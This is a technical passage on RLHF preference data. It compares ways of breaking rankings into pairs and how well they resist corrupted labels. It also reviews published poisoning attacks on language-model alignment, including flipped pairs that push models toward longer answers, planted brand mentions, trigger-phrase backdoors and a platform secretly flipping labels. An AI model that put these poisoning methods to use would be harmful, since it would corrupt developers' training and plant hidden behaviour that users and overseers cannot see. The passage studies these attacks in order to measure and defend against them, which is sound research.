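Disjoint pairs keep their full value because, under the Plackett–Luce model, comparisons that share no response are independent. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use this property, which they credit to Hunter, to get several comparisons from one query. They consider filling the list with copies of the same two items, but warn that the benefit may be an artifact of Plackett–Luce, since a person is unlikely to judge each copy afresh. The independence applies only to random variation in honest rankings, so an attacker who reverses the ranking flips all the disjoint pairs together.

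At k = 9, disjoint pairs allow half as many false comparisons as the winner's pairs and carry more than twice as much information.

The winner's pairs add so little information because they all depend on one choice. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) studies data in which people pick one winner from a set of k items. It compares keeping all k−1 of the winner's pairs with keeping only one, between the winner and a randomly chosen loser. Both methods converge to the true scores, and the upper bounds on their errors are equal up to a constant factor. The extra pairs make the loss about k times as sharply curved around its minimum, which should improve the estimate, but they also make the random part of its gradient about k times as large.

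These are bounds rather than measured errors, so they don't show that the extra pairs are useless. In the equal-score case above, the k−1 pairs are worth 2(k−1)/k independent ones, which never reaches 2. Keeping all eight winner's pairs from a 9-way ranking therefore allows eight times as many false comparisons as keeping one, in return for less than twice the information. (This limit comes from the Plackett–Luce family. Vojnović and Yun show that if people's judgments had uniformly distributed noise, one choice from k items could be worth on the order of k² pairs.)

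Zhu and colleagues prove that, for full rankings, Plackett–Luce and all pairs both recover the true reward, but Plackett–Luce has the smaller variance in large samples. Their guarantees for limited data favor all pairs, because only the Plackett–Luce error bound gets worse with longer rankings. They think this is probably due to a loose proof.

Their simulation supports that explanation. They drew random rewards with three features, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of 4 or 9 responses, and fitted both estimators. Both errors shrank with more data, but the Plackett–Luce error was smaller, and its advantage was larger with 9 responses than with 4. The table above shows the same pattern, since using all pairs keeps 94% of the Plackett–Luce information at k = 4 and 88% at k = 9. The simulation used only uncorrupted rankings, so it doesn't show which estimator handles corrupted ones better.

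### Which pairs give the right scores

Some ways of breaking a ranking give the wrong scores even with unlimited honest data. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the true values as the data grow. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes a condition for consistency that Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved for Plackett–Luce rankings. If the developer compares the response in some position with any response below it, they must compare it with every response below it and weight those comparisons equally.

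Keeping all pairs meets this condition, and so does keeping only the pairs that include the winner. Keeping only neighboring pairs, or only the best against the worst, fails for k ≥ 3 because both methods compare first place with one lower position and skip the rest. The condition applies to pairs chosen by position. A developer who chooses pairs without looking at the order, such as disjoint pairs or one random pair, also gets a consistent estimate, because any two responses in a Plackett–Luce ranking follow the Bradley–Terry model.

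Suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Fitting Bradley–Terry only to adjacent responses in each ranking gives scores of about 1.60, 0.84 and 0. A and C are adjacent only when B ranks above or below both, which happens more often when A did badly or C did well, so A wins 81% of their recorded comparisons instead of 88%. Using only the best and worst responses widens the gaps instead, giving 3.00, 1.19 and 0, because a pair is recorded only when the labeler puts its two responses at opposite ends of the ranking.

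Training only on neighboring pairs can cause as much error as some attacks. When training uses all pairs, an attacker would have to reverse about 7% of the rankings to shrink the gap between A and C from 2 to 1.60.

Khetan and Oh also warn that weighting all pairs equally can be inconsistent for partial rankings. This is compatible with the convergence that Zhu and colleagues prove, because their proof covers full rankings. A full ranking includes every pair whatever the order, but whether a pair appears in a partial ranking can depend on where its responses were ranked, which creates the same kind of bias as keeping only neighboring pairs.

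Dropping ties turns a full ranking into a partial one, and whether the remaining pairs meet the condition depends on where the tie falls. If labelers name only the best of three responses and leave the other two tied, the remaining pairs compare the winner with each of the others, and the condition holds. If they name only the worst and leave the top two tied, training compares first place with third but not with second, and the condition fails. With true scores of 2, 1 and 0, the fitted scores are then about 2.58, 1.05 and 0.

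A ranking with many ties may contain no safe pairs. Khetan and Oh use a response as a winner only if every other response is clearly above or below it, with at least one below. When a labeler sorts nine responses into three tied groups of three, no response qualifies, so a developer who requires consistency would have to discard all 27 pairs of responses from different groups.

*Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives a similar example with 12 implied pairs, none of them safe, and proposes comparing groups of responses instead. The model calculates the probability that every response in the top group beats every response below it, adding up the probabilities of all possible orders within the top group. Three groups of three require two group comparisons with six orders each, which is easy to compute. Reversing the groups produces two false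 group comparisons instead of 27 false pairs. However, the number of possible orders grows very fast with group size, so large ties can require a lot of computation.

This is relevant to InstructGPT, whose developers encouraged ties and then dropped the tied pairs. The size of any resulting bias is hard to predict, because Khetan and Oh assume that the pattern of ties is fixed before anyone ranks the responses, while real labelers tie responses because they seem similar. A small bias may also be worth accepting. In Khetan and Oh's simulations with partial rankings, an inconsistent estimator could have lower error than a consistent one when data were scarce, because its estimates varied less.

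### Weighting pairs by position

The consistency condition requires equal weights only within each position, so a developer can still give different positions different weights. Khetan and Oh derive the weights that minimize their bound on the error. If a pair's winner is in position p of a k-way ranking, the pair's weight is

weight = 1/(k−p),

which is one divided by the number of responses below the winner. In the ranking A, B, C, D, each of A's three pairs has a weight of 1/3, each of B's two pairs has 1/2, and the pair of C and D has 1.

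The pairs won by each position therefore have a total weight of 1, except for last place, which wins none, so a full ranking of k responses has a total weight of k−1. Reversing the ranking changes which responses win but not the weights of the positions, so a reversed 9-way ranking still has a total weight of 8. The total would be 36 if each pair had a weight of 1, or 1 with per-ranking averaging.

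The new weights especially limit the pull on a response that the attacker moves from first to last. If the scores are far apart, a reversed 9-way ranking pulls the best response down by 1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1, or about 2.7, compared with 8 under either pooled pairs or Plackett–Luce. But honest rankings also pull less under the new weights, so a smaller pull doesn't by itself mean that the final scores are more accurate.

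On honest data, weighting the pairs reduces accuracy little or not at all. Khetan and Oh simulated 128,000 people who each ranked their favorites from a random 128 of 1,024 items. Weighted pairs were as accurate as Plackett–Luce and more accurate than equally weighted pairs. On real rankings, the choice of method can matter even less. Khetan and Oh also used each method to combine 5,000 people's full rankings of ten types of sushi, then measured how well the combined order agreed with each person's ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.309 for both Plackett–Luce and the weighted pairs. It was 0.315 for ordering the sushi by total wins, which here gives the same order as fitting Bradley–Terry to all pairs.

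The weights matter more when rankings differ in length. In another simulation, 1,024 people each listed their top 8 of 128 items, and 81,920 people each picked one item from a smaller set. When the smaller sets had just two items, the mean squared error was about ten times as large with equal weights as with position weights, because the long lists contained so many pairs that the two-item choices had little effect on the result.

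An attacker who corrupted all 1,024 long lists, each containing 988 pairs, would control 93% of the pairs with only 1.2% of the submissions. Khetan and Oh's weights would reduce the attacker's share to 9% of the total weight, which is still well above 1.2% because each long list records eight choices and each short one records only one.

### What the developer gives up

If all rankings have the same length, keeping fewer pairs offers much less protection than the counts of false pairs suggest. Suppose many people rank A, B and C, their honest rankings follow Plackett–Luce with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and an attacker reverses a random 10% of the rankings. With unlimited data, the methods give these scores for A and B, with C set to 0:

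| Method | Honest rankings: A, B | 10% reversed: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs or one random pair | 2.00, 1.00 | 1.47, 0.74 |
| Winner against each other response | 2.00, 1.00 | 1.38, 0.48 |
| Weighted by position | 2.00, 1.00 | 1.48, 0.83 |
| Plackett–Luce | 2.00, 1.00 | 1.51, 0.81 |
| Neighbors only | 1.60, 0.84 | 1.22, 0.64 |
| Best against worst | 3.00, 1.19 | 1.94, 0.80 |

Keeping one random pair from each ranking gives exactly the same scores as keeping all three. It removes two thirds of both the false and the honest pairs, so the corrupted share stays the same. Position weights and Plackett–Luce preserve slightly more of the gap between A and C, but neither comes close to undoing the attack. Keeping only the pairs that include the top-ranked response makes the result worse, because a reversal usually puts the worst response on top, and every remaining pair then favors it. Keeping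 only the pair of best and worst responses brings A's score closest to its true value, but only because this method exaggerates scores, which happens to offset the attack.

Keeping fewer pairs also makes the estimates noisier. When the responses are about equally good, a developer who uses disjoint pairs needs 2.7 times as many 9-way rankings to match the precision of using all pairs. With one random pair per ranking, the developer needs nearly 11 times as many.

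Using fewer pairs, or giving each less weight, makes more sense when a few long rankings would otherwise dominate the training data, as in the simulation with lists of different lengths. Disjoint pairs might also reduce the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw when they shuffled InstructGPT's comparisons, because each response would appear in only one pair. But a developer can get much of either benefit without discarding uncorrupted comparisons, by weighting pairs to limit the influence of long rankings and by keeping pairs from the same prompt in one training step to reduce overfitting.

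## What experiments with unreliable rankings have shown

We can calculate how a false ranking changes the loss, but not how much a neural network learns from it when each prompt has only one ranking. Wu and colleagues tested this by corrupting training rankings, then comparing the trained models' scores with clean rankings of other responses. They used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, and trained four language models with DPO, without separate reward models. The models were Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion.

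The experiments used two kinds of corruption on rankings of four responses. Near-tie corruption swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest ratings, which flips one of the six pairs. Top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place, which flips one to three pairs. Each kind was applied to either 40% or all of the training rankings.

The Qwen3 results below use Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Tau is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for guessing and −1 for a reversal.

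| Model and loss | Clean | Near-tie, 40% | Near-tie, all | Top-rank, 40% | Top-rank, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, single pairs | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| 0.6B, Plackett–Luce | 0.288 | 0.268 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.119 |
| 0.6B, robust, ρ = 0.05 | 0.276 | 0.274 | 0.262 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| 0.6B, robust, ρ = 0.10 | 0.284 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.116 |
| 8B, single pairs | 0.316 | 0.291 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
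| 8B, Plackett–Luce | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.103 |
| 8B, robust, ρ = 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.356 | 0.327 | 0.329 | 0.146 |
| 8B, robust, ρ = 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.319 | 0.293 | 0.076 |

With clean labels, the 8B model trained with Plackett–Luce orders about 68% of pairs correctly. Swapping two nearly tied responses in every ranking lowers this to about 66%, as does promoting a response in 40% of rankings. Promoting a response in every ranking lowers it to about 55%, only a little better than guessing.

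The "single pairs" rows use the Bradley–Terry loss on one chosen and one rejected response, so they don't show how the all-pairs loss would perform. If the chosen response is the one ranked first, as is usual, promoting another response to first place in every ranking means the best response is never chosen. That could explain why these models do so badly in the last column.

A full ranking keeps more of the correct order. If the three lower responses are equally likely to be promoted, any pair flips only a third of the time, when its lower member is promoted, so two thirds of the implied pairs are still correct. Fitting either all pairs or Plackett–Luce to many such rankings would put the four responses in the correct order. The low score of 0.103 therefore suggests that a network can lose much of an order that the labels still support on average.

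### How much the robust loss helps

Wu and colleagues report results for both the robust loss and ordinary Plackett–Luce in 14 corrupted settings across the four models. The robust loss does better in all 14, by 0.002 to 0.043, when ρ, the weight on the worst order, is set to 0.05. With clean labels and the same ρ, it does worse on all four models, by 0.002 to 0.015.

Doubling ρ to 0.10 removes most of the benefit. At that value, the method does worse than ordinary Plackett–Luce in 9 of the 14 corrupted settings, including both Qwen3 models when every ranking has a promoted response. Much larger values are harmful. With near-tie corruption in 40% of the rankings, ρ = 0.5 lowers the 0.6B model's tau from 0.268 to 0.103, a much larger drop than the corruption itself caused.

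Any single difference in these results is hard to trust. The paper gives two values of tau for the 0.6B model with clean labels and ρ = 0.10: 0.284 in the main results and 0.261 in a separate comparison of ρ values. They differ by more than most of the gains from the robust loss. The accuracies in that comparison are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests a test set of about 300 prompts and therefore a standard error of about 0.03 for tau. The consistent direction across 14 settings is better evidence for the robust loss than any single gain, although the settings aren't fully independent.

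The damage varies with the model and the training method. When 40% of the rankings have a promoted response, Qwen2.5 7B's tau falls from 0.333 to 0.138 with single pairs but only from 0.390 to 0.341 with Plackett–Luce. Qwen3 8B loses little with either method. With near-tie corruption, the tau of Qwen2.5 7B trained on single pairs rises from 0.333 to 0.365, probably by chance.

In a second experiment, the language model writes fresh responses during training and a fixed reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, ranks them, so any ranking errors come from the reward model. Lengthening the lists from two responses to four doesn't reliably help. For the 8B model, GPT-4 rates the trained model's response above the dataset's chosen one 23.8% of the time with lists of four and 25.0% with lists of two. With the robust loss (ρ = 0.05), these figures rise to 28.9% and 27.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes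 from the robust loss rather than the longer list.

### Both losses on machine-made rankings

Katkuri and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce with the all-pairs loss by training reward models with each on GPT-5.6 Luna's rankings of robot images. A simulated robot arm then learned from each reward model. The table shows how often the arm completed each task at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

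| Images per ranking | Drawer: Plackett–Luce | Drawer: all pairs | Door: Plackett–Luce | Door: all pairs | Button: Plackett–Luce | Button: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 83% | 40% | 44% | 22% | 36% |
| 4 | 86% | 84% | 48% | 52% | 41% | 45% |
| 5 | 81% | 89% | 54% | 47% | 26% | 7% |

The all-pairs method has the higher average in six of the nine comparisons and Plackett–Luce in three. The largest difference is on the button task with five images, where Plackett–Luce leads by 19 points. The p-value for that difference is 0.045 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.405 after, so it is weak evidence for Plackett–Luce.

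The runs vary too much to show which loss works better. On the door task with five images, the difference ranges from 85 points in favor of all pairs to 90 points in favor of Plackett–Luce, depending on the run. With five runs and this much variation, the average difference would have to reach about 85 points to be statistically significant. The training data for the two losses also soon diverged, because each robot's behavior determined which images GPT-5.6 Luna ranked next.

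More implied pairs didn't reliably make a better reward model. Each run collected about 728 rankings. Ranking five images gives ten pairs, so training on all of them used about 7,280 comparisons, while another version asked for a single comparison each time and used only 728. The success rates were 89%, 47% and 7% with the five-image rankings and 89%, 39% and 38% with single comparisons. These results vary too much between runs to show that either method is better, but they fit the earlier point that ten pairs from one ranking are worth much less than ten separate judgments.

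The errors in this experiment were natural rather than adversarial. GPT-5.6 Luna had to give a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle", so it probably ordered some similar images arbitrarily. Katkuri and colleagues don't report an error rate, so it's unclear how the success rates depend on the number of false pairs. A model that confuses similar images also makes different mistakes from an attacker who moves the best image to last place.

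Theory and experiment also diverge in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025), which examines how many rankings a learner needs. Lee, Yi and Oh note that earlier guarantees for ranking feedback fail to improve with longer rankings and can even get worse. According to Katkuri and colleagues, they prove that longer rankings can help under the Plackett–Luce model if the learner chooses informative items to rank. Yet they also find that breaking the rankings into pairs is faster to compute and works better in practice than fitting Plackett–Luce. This is a reason to keep the all-pairs loss for learning efficiently from few rankings, but it does not show whether that loss resists tampering.

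### When a preference is almost certain

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) calculates how fragile a model's predictions become when a preference is nearly certain. A dataset might compare response A with C and C with B, but never A with B. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating B are the odds of A beating C multiplied by the odds of C beating B.

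In the paper's example, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, so the model should predict that A beats B about 67% of the time. If training lowers the predicted probability that A beats C to 98.01%, the prediction for A against B falls to 50%. If training raises that probability to 99.99%, the prediction for A against B rises to 99.5% by the paper's formula, although the paper reports 96%.

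An attacker could cause either change by flipping about 1% of the labels. In 10,000 comparisons of A with C, C would win 100 if no labels were flipped. Flipping 99 of A's wins lowers A's win rate from 99% to 98.01% and changes the prediction by 17 points. Flipping 99 of C's wins instead raises A's win rate to 99.99% and changes the prediction by 33 points. A check for labels that contradict the majority would miss this more damaging attack, because the attack removes nearly all such labels.

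Xu and Kankanhalli show where a model's predictions are unstable, but not how often a trained reward model encounters such cases.

### Flipping pairs one at a time

Much of the research on noisy preferences flips the labels of individual pairs. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They flipped up to 40% of the labels at random and measured how often the models preferred the larger digit in new pairs.

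| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (logistic) loss | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid loss | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |

In theory, the better response still gets the higher fitted score as long as fewer than 50% of labels are flipped at random. But the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy fell to 58.3%, probably because the network memorized false labels over a hundred passes through the data. Memorization may also have contributed to the damage in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

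The sigmoid loss is symmetric, which means that the losses for the two possible labels of a pair always add up to the same number. If z is the winner's score minus the loser's, the sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + exp z), and its two values add up to 1. When a fraction f of labels is false, the average loss for a pair is

(1−f) × loss(z) + f × loss(−z) = (1−2f) × loss(z) + f.

As long as f is below one half, false labels scale down the sigmoid loss and add a constant, but the same scores still minimize it. At a score gap of 3, a false label pulls about 20 times as hard as a correct one under Bradley–Terry, while under the sigmoid loss both have a pull of 0.045. However, the sigmoid loss can recover only the order of the responses, not the true distances between their scores.

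The difference was smaller in tests on language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o-mini compared the model's responses with reference responses. Flipping the preferences in 40% of the pairs lowered the win rate of ordinary DPO from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic's HH dataset, and from 60.3% to 55.5% on a version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt. With the sigmoid loss, the win rate fell from 85.8% to 82.1% on HH and from 63.3% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback.

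### What separate flips can show about rankings

Suppose one attack reverses a random 10% of rankings of more than two responses, while another gives every implied pair a separate 10% chance of flipping. Each pair is equally likely to be false under either attack. Because the all-pairs loss is a sum over pairs, its average is also the same, whatever scores the reward model gives. With unlimited data, the two attacks would produce identical scores.

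Tests that flip comparisons separately can therefore estimate the average effect of randomly reversing whole rankings on the all-pairs loss. The protection that symmetric losses give against separate flips also applies to reversed rankings, if training uses all the pairs and the attacker chooses which rankings to reverse at random.

The attacks differ in how the errors cluster. In a 9-way ranking, response 1 loses an average of 0.8 wins under either attack. With separate flips, that loss varies from one ranking to the next with a standard deviation of 0.85. With reversals, the response loses all eight wins or none, and the standard deviation is 2.4. If only a few rankings cover a subject, a random reversal attack might miss that subject's data completely or seriously damage it. For response 5, in the middle of the ranking, separate flips can raise or lower the number of wins, but a reversal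 never changes it.

Separate flips also create cycles. If each pair flips with probability f, any three responses form a cycle with probability f(1−f), which is 9% when f is 10% and 24% when f is 40%. A 9-way ranking contains 84 groups of three, so a 10% flip rate would produce about 7.6 cycles per ranking on average. Reversing a whole ranking produces none, so a defense that looks for cycles could do well in a test with separate flips and still miss every reversed ranking. Plackett–Luce needs an order and can't train directly on comparisons that contain a cycle, so tests with separate flips don't compare it fairly with the all-pairs loss.

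Nishimori and colleagues assume that the chance of a false label doesn't depend on which responses are compared. They list this as a limitation because people mislabel similar responses more often. An attacker who chooses which comparisons to reverse departs further from this assumption. If the attacker concentrates the reversals on one feature, such as citing sources, a test with random flips at the same overall rate could make the attack look harmless.

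They also allow for errors that favor one side, such as those of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to an older model's. But their theory requires error rates below 50%, and this annotator is wrong every time the older model's response is better. If all the labels came from such annotators, no loss function could identify those cases, because the labels would be the same whichever response was better.

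### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains a language-model reward model on reversed rankings with both Plackett–Luce and the all-pairs loss. Wu and colleagues corrupted rankings but compared Plackett–Luce with single pairs, while Katkuri and colleagues used all the pairs but didn't introduce errors.

A direct test would use the same set of rankings for both losses and corrupt the same ones. Reversing 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of them would show how the damage grows. The test should also include versions that only demote the best response or promote the worst, since the two losses weight those moves so differently. To separate the effect of the number of false pairs from that of their arrangement, it could compare each reversed 4-way ranking with six rankings that each have one pair of neighbors swapped. Both attacks flip six pairs, but the second spreads them over six prompts.

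It also matters which rankings are corrupted. Experimenters should choose them at random in one version of the attack, and in another choose those where a feature such as citing sources separates the top responses from the bottom ones. They would then measure the reward model's overall accuracy on clean rankings and how it scores that feature.

Accuracy alone could miss much of the effect. In the earlier four-response example with 10% of rankings reversed, both losses kept the right order, and the gaps they produced between the top two responses differed by only 0.05 points. Detecting a difference that small would require measuring the score gaps over several training runs and far more than 300 test prompts. About 5,000 prompts would reduce the standard error of tau to 0.007. The computation should be manageable, since Wu and colleagues trained each model on fixed rankings in about an hour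 on eight consumer graphics cards.

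## How to count a poison rate

Reversing 1% of the rankings in a dataset can falsify more than 1% of its pairs, or less, so a poison rate means little without its unit. There are five natural ways to state one:

- by rankings: corrupted rankings divided by all rankings
- by implied pairs: pairs that come from corrupted rankings divided by all pairs
- by flipped pairs: pairs whose direction the attacker changed divided by all pairs
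- by loss weight: the corrupted rankings' share of the total weight in the training loss
- by annotators: dishonest annotators divided by all annotators

A single comparison counts here as a ranking of two responses. To convert from rankings to implied pairs, we need to know whether the corrupted rankings are longer than average:

rate by implied pairs = rate by rankings × (average pairs per corrupted ranking / average pairs per ranking).

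Not every pair in a corrupted ranking is false, so there is a second step:

rate by flipped pairs = rate by implied pairs × share of those pairs that flipped.

The share of a ranking's pairs that flip is 1 if the order is reversed, one half on average if the order is random, and 2/k if one of k responses moves from one end to the other. If an attacker moves the worst response to first place in 1% of nine-way rankings, only 0.22% of all pairs flip.

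The poison rate by loss weight equals the rate by implied pairs if training pools the pairs, and the rate by rankings if training averages the loss within each ranking. For the Plackett–Luce loss, we count choices, and a ranking of k responses has k−1 of them. None of these rates measures harm directly, because a false label can affect the reward model much more than an honest one.

### When every ranking has the same length

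A dataset of 10,000 nine-way rankings contains 360,000 pairs. Reversing 100 of the rankings flips 3,600 pairs, or 1%. With 10,000 four-way rankings, reversing 100 flips 600 of 60,000 pairs, which is also 1%. The longer rankings produce six times as many flipped pairs, but the rate is the same because they also produce six times as many correct pairs.

So the number of false pairs doesn't show that rank-breaking has made a dataset more poisoned. When all rankings have the same length, the poison rate is the same whether we count it by rankings, by implied pairs, or by loss weight under any of the losses above.

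### When lengths vary

The percentage of corrupted rankings differs from the percentage of corrupted pairs when an attacker corrupts rankings that are longer or shorter than average. The true distribution of lengths in InstructGPT's rankings isn't public, so suppose each length from 4 to 9 was equally common. A ranking then yields 19.3 pairs on average, while a nine-way ranking yields 36. If an attacker corrupts 1% of the rankings, all of them nine-way, those rankings supply 1% × 36/19.3 = 1.86% of the pairs.

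| Which 1% of rankings | Share of pairs | Share of Plackett–Luce choices | Share of weight with per-ranking averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-way only | 1.86% | 1.45% | 1% |
| Chosen at random (average) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Four-way only | 0.31% | 0.55% | 1% |

The poison rate rises only when rankings vary in length and the attacker favors long ones. For the higher rate to carry more weight in training, the developer also has to pool the pairs.

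The gap can be much wider when a dataset mixes a few long rankings with many single pairs. For example, an attacker might reverse 100 of the rankings in a dataset of 99,000 single pairs and 1,000 nine-way rankings.

| What we count | Corrupted | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling tasks | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Nine-way rankings | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Pairs | 3,600 | 135,000 | 2.67% |
| Plackett–Luce choices | 800 | 107,000 | 0.75% |
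| Loss weight with per-ranking averaging | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The poison rate for the same attack is 0.1% if we count all tasks and 10% if we count only long rankings. The 0.1% would reassure a manager who audits tasks, but an attacker would have to falsify 3,600 single comparisons to put as many false pairs into the data. The 10% matters if the long rankings cover a subject that the single pairs don't. If the attacker picked 100 tasks at random instead, about 99 would be single pairs and one would be a nine-way ranking, for an average of 135 corrupted pairs, or 0.1% of all pairs.

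With rankings of up to nine responses, the poison rate by pairs can be at most 36 times the rate by tasks, because a nine-way ranking yields 36 pairs and every task yields at least one. In the mixed dataset, the rate by pairs is 27 times as high.

### Counting people

If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had all ranked the same number of prompts, each would have supplied about 830 of the 33,207 training rankings, or 2.5%. Those 830 rankings would break into roughly 5,000 to 30,000 pairwise comparisons.

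The conversion from annotators to rankings has two more factors:

rate by rankings = rate by annotators × (average rankings per dishonest annotator / average rankings per annotator) × share of their rankings that they corrupt.

Both factors can be far from 1. Labeling work is rarely divided equally, and a contractor who did 10% of it could corrupt 10% of the rankings while the rate by annotators stayed at 2.5%. A cautious contractor with an equal share might corrupt one in ten of their own rankings, or about 83, which is 0.25% of all rankings.

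One contractor can therefore corrupt enough rankings for any attack that needs less than 2.5% of the total. However, that contractor may not be shown the particular rankings the attack requires.

### Published attacks and their units

The poison rate in most published attacks is a share of pairs, even in some attacks that the researchers describe in terms of rankings or annotators. In *RLHFPoison*, an early example, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) imagine a dishonest annotator and call their attack RankPoison, but it flips single pairs, about 16,500 (5%) of a dataset of 330,000. To make a language model write longer answers, the attacker searches the whole dataset for pairs in which the shorter response won, keeps those whose two responses get similar scores from a clean reward model, and flips the ones with the largest difference in length.

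One annotator could not carry out this attack. If 40 people had shared the labeling equally, each would have handled about 410 of the 16,500 chosen pairs, so the attack would need all 40. A rate of 5% by pairs assumes that the attacker has access to the finished label file.

The choice of which pairs to flip also matters at a fixed poison rate. After RankPoison, the language model wrote a longer answer than the clean model for 73.1% of test prompts. Flipping a random 5%, drawn from the pairs in which the shorter response won, gave 57.1%. We can compare these results directly because they share the same dataset, unit and number of flips, and differ only in the choice of pairs.

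Attackers can also add new pairs. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs that favored mentions of a target, such as Coca Cola, in a chosen tone. One of their datasets, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), has 349,000 training pairs on 39,000 prompts, drawn from votes on Reddit. They added 3,500 pairs and reported a poison rate of 1%. They also put 2,000 of the planted responses into the data for the earlier fine-tuning step. The rate there was higher, at 5.1%, because that step uses one response per prompt, which makes the total nine times smaller. Their other dataset, HH-RLHF, has one pair per entry, so the larger number of planted items gave the higher rate. The 2,000 added pairs made up 4.6% of the data, and the 1,000 fine-tuning responses made up 2.3%.

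Flipping an existing pair changes the margin twice as much as adding a new one. If 60 people vote for A and 40 for B, an attacker can produce a tie by changing 10 votes or by adding 20. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), a method for finding how many corrupted records a leaderboard's ranking can withstand, therefore counts an altered record as about two forged ones.

In a reward model, the ratio between the effect of flipping a pair and that of adding a false one depends on the scores. Flipping a pair changes each response's pull by 1. Adding a false pair between two responses with equal scores changes each pull by 0.5, which gives the same factor of two. If the better response scores 3 points higher, the added pair changes each pull by 0.95, almost as much as a flip, because the honest label that a flip removes had a pull of only about 0.05.

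Some attackers can also edit the prompts. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models with DPO on 42,537 pairs and found that poisoning 0.5% of them, roughly 212, was enough to produce harmful responses. Their attack appends a trigger phrase to each poisoned prompt, and the harmful behavior appears when a user's prompt contains the trigger. Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned pairs. Flipping a well-chosen 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. An attacker who can only reorder responses cannot add a trigger, so we can infer little about corrupted rankings from the 0.5% figure.

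People often cite such figures without these details. *SAFER* (2025), a study of how reward models represent safety, cites the 0.5% figure alongside another attack that flips 0.3% of preference labels. Both are percentages of pairs, but the lower rate doesn't show that the second attack is more efficient, because the attackers have different powers and goals.

The total can also be a subset of the data. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider a training platform that secretly flips a customer's labels on one subject, hate speech. Their attack rates, from 25% to 100%, are shares of the pairs on that subject. If the subject made up 4% of a dataset, an attack rate of 25% would flip 1% of all pairs. At an attack rate of 100%, which flips every label on the subject but leaves the rest of the dataset alone, the accuracy of their smaller reward model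 fell from 65.7% to 59.1%. For an attack on one subject, the rate within the subject is probably more informative, but readers also need the rate across the whole dataset.

Wu and colleagues are unusual in counting corrupted rankings rather than corrupted pairs. When they swap two neighbors in 40% of their four-way rankings, only 6.7% of the implied pairs flip. Promoting a lower response to first place in 40% of the rankings flips 13.3% of pairs on average, if each lower response is equally likely to move. When Nishimori and colleagues flip 40% of their labels, they flip 40% of the pairs. Both studies report results at "40%", but the share of flipped pairs is three to six times higher in Nishimori and colleagues' data.

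### Budgets stated as a number of flips

Theoretical papers often report a number of labels instead of a rate. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, look for the smallest set of pairs an attacker must flip to steer DPO toward a chosen language model. They assume the attacker can flip each pair independently.

An attacker who reorders rankings has fewer options than Yang and colleagues' attacker, because the flipped pairs must be consistent with an order, and so needs to flip at least as many pairs. But reordering a single ranking can flip many pairs at once. A nine-way ranking contains 36 pairs, so 13 of them contain 468. If no attack with 500 flipped pairs can succeed, then no attack on 13 nine-way rankings can succeed either.

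We can sometimes show that an attacker needs more rankings than dividing by 36 suggests. Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of flips from how far one flip can shift the gradient of the loss. In their setting, a score is a weighted sum of features and no response's feature vector is longer than 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2, up to a constant. A nine-way ranking whose pairs all enter the loss can shift it by at most 40, the largest total number of places that nine responses can move. That is equal to 20 flips, so if the minimum is 2,000 flipped pairs, an attacker needs at least 100 nine-way rankings, compared with the 56 we get from dividing by 36.

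The number of flipped labels doesn't reliably measure harm either. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that takes a poisoned dataset and looks for one with fewer flips that produces the same reward function.

Counting corrupted rankings instead of flipped pairs can disable a defense. In Yang, Xu and Lai's *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the developer sets K to the largest number of pairs an attacker could have flipped, and training leaves out the K pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most. The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips. A developer who fears 100 corrupted nine-way rankings might set K to 100, but reversing one such ranking flips 36 pairs, so this covers only two reversals. K should be 3,600, and training then leaves out 3,600 pairs, most of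 them probably honest.

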